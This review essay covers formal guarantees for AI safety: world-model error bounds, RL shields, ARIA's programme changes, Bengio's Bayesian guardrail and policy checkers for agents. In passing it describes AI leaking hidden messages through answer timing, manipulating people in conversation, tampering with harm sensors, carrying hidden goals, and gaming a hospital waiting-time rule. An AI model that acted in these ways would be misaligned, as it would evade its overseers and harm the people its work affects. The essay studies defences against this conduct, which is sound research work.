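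Suppose the safe dose of a drug depends on how fast the kidneys clear it, and this speed varies sixfold between patients. An AI that knows nothing about a patient's kidneys can still guarantee safety by giving everyone the dose that is safe for patients who clear the drug most slowly. But most patients would then get too little for the drug to work. To safely give them an effective dose, the AI would need data on their kidneys, such as a blood test.

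A person's behaviour is harder to bound than their kidney function. The proposal to make an AI safe whatever people do can work for a slow vehicle near pedestrians, because people can only run so fast. It works badly for an AI that holds conversations, because a person might do almost anything after a conversation.

One commenter asked Ammann how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another sketched an answer, using a safeguard that Ammann had proposed against hidden messages. The AI would have to prove that its solution is the only correct one. It could then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If no message of fewer than N bits can manipulate a person, people could safely ask the AI up to N − 1 such questions. The commenter admitted that nobody knows a good value for N, and that the AI could leak more information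 through the time it takes to answer. The method would also suit only certain problems in fields such as mathematics and engineering, because questions like those patients ask a doctor hardly ever have only one correct answer.

### How quickly confidence runs out

Dalrymple and colleagues let a world model carry its own uncertainty, and they give a formula for what this does to a guarantee in a simple case. Suppose someone has proved that a policy is safe for n steps relative to the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step. Then the policy will be safe in the real world with probability at least

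(1 − ε)ⁿ

The reasoning is that the proof applies if the model is right at every step. The chance of this is at least 1 − ε for one step, (1 − ε)² for two, and so on.

| Number of steps | Confidence if ε = 0.001 | Confidence if ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% |

A controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day. For 99% confidence over one day, the model could be wrong on at most about one step in 8.6 million.

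Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the limit ε holds at each step given that the model was right at every earlier step. If ε limits only the risk of each step taken separately, the bound drops to 1 − nε, which for ε = 0.001 is 90% after 100 steps and zero after 1,000. Both formulas give a minimum, and the true probability of safety may be much higher, because many model errors do no harm and errors can be correlated. For example, if the model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong from the start and is otherwise always right, confidence stays at 99.9% however long the policy runs.

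A bigger problem is that no proof can supply ε, because it measures the gap between the model and the world. Someone has to estimate it from tests and experience, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that such estimates may fail when conditions change. A capable AI makes this worse because it searches for plans that do well in the model, and some plans may do well only because the model is mistaken. The model may therefore be wrong much more often in situations the AI brings about than in those where engineers tested it.

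Dickson expects guarantees to cover short periods at best. Ammann replies that short periods can be enough. In the black-box Simplex architecture, for example, the verifier may need to check only about two steps ahead that the backup controller could still take over. But ten proofs of 100 steps each give the model as many opportunities to be wrong as one proof of 1,000 steps. Shorter periods help only if someone corrects the model between proofs, or if a runtime monitor detects that observations no longer match the model and switches to the backup.

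Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. That conclusion is hasty, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor checks. Still, when the model is poor, the monitor and the backup have to provide most of the safety, and they can do so only if the damage is slow enough to notice and possible to stop. Damage to a power grid often meets both conditions, but the spread of a virus that has already left the laboratory does not.

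### Rules that nobody can write

Even a perfect world model would not settle what counts as harm. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot that must not misinform people. Requiring all its output to be true isn't enough, because a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that any easier measure is vulnerable to Goodhart's law. Suppose a hospital's AI must ensure that no patient waits more than four hours in the emergency department. It could comply by keeping patients in ambulances outside, and a verifier would correctly confirm that it had obeyed the rule. Designers can try to learn the rule from people's choices instead, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that even infinite data usually fit several different sets of preferences.

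Ordinary software can be just as hard to specify. *Specifications Don't Exist* (Dodds, 2025) describes several years of work on the PDF format at the verification company Galois. PDF has an official standard, but many files break it, and the programs that open them repair the mistakes in slightly different ways. Most files in a large collection were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Galois's specification captured neither what existing programs do nor what they should do.

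Mike Dodds contrasts the PDF format with compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems), which have clear boundaries and an agreed purpose. He expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify all of these and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." Two months later, he was astonished to report that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was already quite good at proving theorems. If experts cannot agree on what a valid PDF is, they are unlikely to agree on a complete definition of harm to an economy.

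Ammann replies that a specification can list conditions to avoid in a particular setting, without capturing everything people value. AI can help by finding cases where a draft rule gives surprising results. Listing conditions works where engineers know which ones matter. Power grid operators can list the voltages and frequencies that damage equipment, but there is no such list for an economy, where a change that harms one group often helps another.

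Ammann also argues that most other approaches to AI safety face the same gap between what people write and what they mean, and that a formal specification at least lets everyone inspect it. That is fair, but a proof checker accepts anything that satisfies the rule as written, including unforeseen kinds of harm that a human judge could recognise.

### How much generality is left

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of systems that can run any program and modify themselves without limit. It attributes this limit to computation itself, drawing on Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property.

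But a gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every possible program. In Omohundro's design, the AI must supply a proof with each solution, and the gatekeeper blocks any solution that lacks a valid one. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025) adds that lots of real code is much simpler than the extreme cases behind such theorems. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out gatekeepers, but they will have to block some safe actions along with the unsafe ones. The combined system is not fully general, even if the AI behind the gatekeeper is.

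Ammann accepts a narrower scope. She thinks the approach best suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as the control of power grids and supply chains. She does not consider it promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She hopes that many narrow applications will add up to broad protection. Her view is fairly close to that of Dickson, who expects formal methods to keep making cars, power plants and water treatment safer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research priorities, but describes sound abstractions of physical laws as "challenging to construct".

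Hatfield-Dodds thinks this narrower scope undermines the case for the approach. He complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but to current or near-future AI when arguing that rigorous guarantees are needed. He concedes that the two arguments often come from different people. The criticism still applies to Ammann's post, because she wants to contain AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology, the subject her models would handle worst. Such an AI could do useful work behind a gatekeeper without talking to the public, for instance by scheduling power stations. But a gatekeeper on the power grid would not constrain the general chatbots that companies already offer to everyone.

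### ARIA's change of course

ARIA has turned its programme towards software. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled a planned £18 million award to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that gatekeepers would need. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the money to the programme's tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs.

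ARIA then made cybersecurity its priority and dropped a planned funding round for physical applications, which was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's programme page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser.

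Ammann writes in the second version of the programme thesis (May 2026) that the programme changed direction because AI has progressed faster than ARIA expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, beginning with software that is harder to attack. ARIA warns in its call for cybersecurity proposals that AI is rapidly making flaws easier to find and exploit. Dalrymple points out that feedback is much faster in information technology than in physical systems, so the work can have an effect sooner.

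ARIA says its conviction in the programme's vision is unchanged, and neither reason is a concession to the critics. The new thesis still includes plans for physical systems in fields such as energy, transport and medical devices. Some of these would combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, and the certificate would cover all three together. But the thesis does not aim for certified autonomy with models of epidemics, the climate and the economy. It suggests that verifiers may have to check such models for consistency rather than correctness. It also notes that as proofs become easier, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which is close to Mike Dodds's argument.

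The programme is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, a further call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and had a deadline of 31 October 2026. These teams will work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks what they build, according to the funding page. ARIA let its existing projects on physical systems run to their planned end and considered extending a few. But without the second round, the programme will probably produce less evidence about gatekeepers outside software before it finishes at the end of 2027.

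## Evidence on models, specifications and the cost of proof

Since 2023, researchers have built several shields for environments they could not fully describe in advance. Each shield relies on a model that may be wrong, so these experiments test the critics' main worry on a small scale.

### Shields that learn their model

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, shielded agents that learned to play Atari games from pixels. The shield started without a model of the games and received only labels showing whether the agent had broken a safety rule, such as never crashing the car. A neural network learned to predict what would happen next, and the shield used it to simulate 512 possible futures before each action. If fewer than about 99% of them looked safe over the next 30 steps, a backup policy took over. The backup policy was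 also trained from scratch to avoid violations.

| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

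The shield reduced violations by 21% to 97% with almost no loss in score, probably because breaking these rules also tends to be bad play. Each figure comes from a single training run of 10 million steps, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Even the best result left more than 10,000 violations.

The paper proves a guarantee, but only for a very accurate model. In every state, the probability that the model assigns to any event in the next step may be off by at most ε/n, where ε is the permitted error in the estimated risk and n is the number of steps the shield looks ahead. With the Atari settings (ε = 0.09 and n = 30), this limit is 0.003. If the model assigns a 2% chance to a crash in the next step, the true chance must be between 1.7% and 2.3%. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the true ones, but the experiment does not show that they got this close.

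A more cautious design uses a model that estimates its own uncertainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses Gaussian processes, which predict a range of outcomes that widens where data are scarce. The shield permits an action only if a backup controller could then almost certainly return the system to a known safe region. The shielded agents committed some violations early in training, when the model was still poor, but none at the end of training in any of ten control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The designers had to supply the backup controller and the safe region, which matter most for safety.

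The loss of reward from shielding varied widely. In one pole-balancing task, the shielded agent scored 31. Two other agents, which had learned to respect the rule only on average, scored 152 and 171 but broke it in 2% and 19% of episodes. In the hardest task, a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables, the robot never fell, but only because the shield overrode the agent at every step and left the backup controller in charge throughout.

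*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) starts with more knowledge, because its shield is given the possible transitions, though not their probabilities. The shield counts the transitions that occur, puts an interval around each probability and assumes the worst value in the interval. Every 1,000 episodes, it updates the intervals and recomputes which actions to permit. It normally permits an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability.

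In one of the five test environments, the agent has to collect rewards near a gravity well without falling in. Without a shield, it learned a policy that was unsafe in 99% of episodes and scored 30. With the learned shield, 4% of episodes were unsafe and the score was 8. With a shield given the true probabilities, 4.5% were unsafe and the score was 20. Not having the true probabilities therefore reduced the score by more than half but did not make the agent less safe.

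The results also depend on how far ahead the shield looks. In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one whose risk emerges gradually, then stays on that road for 100 steps.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.6 | 40.1% | 9.6 |
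| 50 | 13.2% | 19.4 | 40.1% | 9.6 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.3 | 0% | 5.1 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.2 | 0% | 5.1 |

Ammann's two-step check works only if a backup controller could still take over, as the crossroads example shows. Once the agent is on the dangerous road, no backup controller can turn it around, so a shield has to check the whole road before the agent sets out.

The learned shield did worse in a simulation of two aircraft. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, because the shield could rarely find an action that met its limit and had to permit whichever ones looked least risky. These tended to be actions the agent had already tried often, since their intervals were narrower. According to Brorholt and colleagues, this can keep an agent on a mediocre route when a safer one exists. To reduce the problem, they let the agent take a random action 5% of the time during training, even one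 that the shield would block. The agent then gathers better data, but without any guarantee of safety during training.

### Guarantees from data

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds shields from intervals that contain all the true probabilities with 95% confidence. Each shield keeps the risk within its limit for every combination of values in those intervals, so its guarantee also holds with 95% confidence. In tests with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state, the paper reports that these shields always met the required level of safety. Shields built from a single best estimate of each probability often missed it when samples were scarce. But in a version of Pac-Man with slippery floors, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

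The Pac-Man tests also give the proponents some support, because they show how much a model can leave out. The maze has 28 free cells, so there are up to 2²⁸, or about 268 million, arrangements of coins for each position of Pac-Man and the ghost. The model can leave out the coins because they clearly don't affect safety, and without them it has only 4,624 states. It is much harder to know which facts about a hospital patient are safe to leave out.

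No amount of data can show that something never happens. The paper therefore assumes either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. Suppose the engineers of the small water tank measure demand 20,000 times and never see demand drain 2 units in a step. At 95% confidence, the probability of a 2-unit drain could still be as high as 1 in 6,700 per step, or about once every two hours if the tank takes one step per second.

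Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, address the way small risks add up. They divide a total risk budget among the steps, so an agent with a 5% budget over 100 steps might get 0.05% per step. If the shield knows the true probabilities, the guarantee holds from the first step. If it has to learn them, the agent must first try every action in every state roughly this many times, up to a constant factor:

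(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

Here H is the number of steps within which danger must become visible, ε′ is the tolerated error, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 states, 5 actions, H = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives more than 11 billion tries of each action in each state. In practice, far fewer tries were enough for the learned shields to reach their safety targets in almost all the small test environments. Most of the cases where they missed their targets were in the larger environments.

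The agent has to take even dangerous actions repeatedly before the guarantee begins, which is a bigger problem than the number of repetitions. This is unacceptable if an action could release a virus. *Robust Shielding* avoids the problem by sampling from a simulator, where such actions are harmless, but then someone has to show that the simulator matches reality.

These statistical guarantees cover models with at most a few thousand states. A version of *RECREG* that plays Seaquest from pixels earned more reward than every rival method in the test and had a low rate of violations, but its guarantee again depends on the accuracy of a neural network. Heck and colleagues likewise write that combining adaptive shields with their own method gives provable safety if there is already a formal guarantee of the model's accuracy.

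### Considering every plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that uses many theories of how the world works instead of committing to one model. The guardrail gives each theory a starting probability (its prior) and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule as data arrive. Before the agent acts, the guardrail finds the highest risk of harm that any plausible theory predicts and rejects the action if this risk is above a limit.

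To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if

P(theory) ≥ α · (combined probability of this theory and all those ranked above it)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and predict that an action will cause harm with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 40% respectively. At α = 0.2, the most pessimistic theory is excluded, because 10% is less than a fifth of the total. The highest remaining risk is 5%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit permits the action. At α = 0.05, the pessimistic theory counts and the guardrail rejects the action. Simply averaging the three predictions gives a risk of 6.1%, which would pass.

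The guarantee holds because evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. The probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. So if the designer sets α below δ times that prior, the true theory stays on the plausible list forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it is on the list, an action's true risk can't exceed the highest risk under any listed theory.

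This removes the need to know the correct model, but that model must still be among the theories considered. The guardrail also needs a definition of harm and enough computing power to update all the probabilities. It may also need a tiny α. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires an α below about 1 in 20,000. A realistic set of theories about the world would be vastly larger, so the guardrail would have to account for even very improbable theories.

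Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high, so the agent has to seek reward without getting too much of it. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls, a guardrail with α near 0 prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every arm, so the agent earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few arms and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions. This small test confirms the trade-off between safety and usefulness but does not show that the more cautious rule manages it better than averaging does.

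The paper also considers an agent that interferes with the sensors that record harm. As long as the sensors work, a theory about actual harm and one about recorded harm fit the data equally well. If α is small enough, both theories very likely stay on the list, so the guardrail can reject the first attempt at interference, provided that interference counts as harmful under the theory about actual harm.

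Bengio's group has since developed the idea into a proposal called Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it as a guardrail for other AI systems. Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

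Such a predictor might itself be dangerous, but to cause serious harm it would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that this is improbable if training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. They prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about the training process and about how rare such predictors are.

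This bound concerns hidden goals. It measures harm by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available data, and it excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A predictor could therefore satisfy the bound and still approve a toxic drug if nothing in its data suggested that the drug was toxic. The design also depends on a program that separates facts from people's claims in the training text. The paper lists requirements for this program but gives no finished algorithm.

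### Turning written policies into rules

Companies already have written policies for AI agents that browse the web and use software, which makes these agents a practical test of whether formal specifications can work. *ShieldAgent* (2025) describes a system that checks an agent's actions against logical rules. For each action, it looks up the relevant rules and similar past cases, then plans how to check whether each condition in the rules is true. One condition might be that the user has agreed to a purchase. The logic can be exact, but the result still depends on judging each condition correctly, so the system would allow the purchase if it wrongly concluded that the user had agreed.

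*VeriGuard* (2025) comes closer to a gatekeeper because it includes a proof. It takes a description of the agent and a security request in plain language, and generates a short program that approves or rejects actions, along with formal constraints on that program. It then proves that the program satisfies the constraints. When the agent proposes an action that breaks the policy, the system can block the action, end the task or work out a new plan with the agent.

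The proof does not show that the constraints express what the person wanted. Suppose a hospital asks that no patient records leave the organisation, and the resulting constraint forbids attaching records to emails sent to outside addresses. The program could enforce this constraint perfectly and still let the agent copy a record into a folder that an outside contractor can open. A rule about folders would prevent this, but only if someone foresees the problem.

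A buyer judging such a system would want to know what share of violations it catches and how often it blocks safe actions. Neither figure follows from a proof, so someone has to measure both on examples that people have labelled, such as the 3,110 in *ShieldAgent*'s benchmark. The results may not hold outside the benchmark.

Both systems check actions against rules without trying to predict all the consequences. That is enough for a rule like "no payment above £1,000 without a manager's approval", which depends only on the amount and the approval, but not for a rule against giving harmful advice.

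### What cheaper proofs can change

In the shielding experiments, proofs seldom took most of the time or effort. The 2017 shield for a simulated car, for instance, took 2 seconds to compute. Even if proofs were instant, the *RECREG* agent would still have to try each action as many times as before, and engineers would still have to measure how much water people use. A better prover can show more quickly that a conclusion follows from a model, but it can't show that the model is true.

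Making proofs easier to find would help with the hopping robot. The shield took over at every step because the region that Goodall could verify as safe was too small for the robot to hop in. For some exact methods of finding such regions, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. AI that is good at finding proofs might verify a larger region, which would give the agent more freedom without making the model less accurate.

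Software should benefit most, because engineers have the full program and don't have to infer its behaviour from measurements. ARIA says that AI agents now write code much faster than human engineers, and that verification has not kept up. Its eight cybersecurity projects will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware.

In its current call for further teams, ARIA asks for proofs that would be intractable without AI. Each team must state which attacks its proof covers and what the proof assumes. If the programme's separate team of attackers breaks into a component whose proof is valid, the fault must lie in the assumptions, the specification or something the proof left out. The projects could therefore provide evidence on how often a correct proof fails to protect a real system and on what proofs cost.

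ARIA's projects outside software offer much less evidence so far. An earlier call sought uses for gatekeepers in energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, but ARIA's programme and funding pages give no measured results from any of them. The one project that ARIA describes in detail concerns the supply of medicines. Its team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses for the technology. It is now working with companies to build and test systems. The interviews give an idea of how much human work a model can need before anyone tries to prove anything about it.
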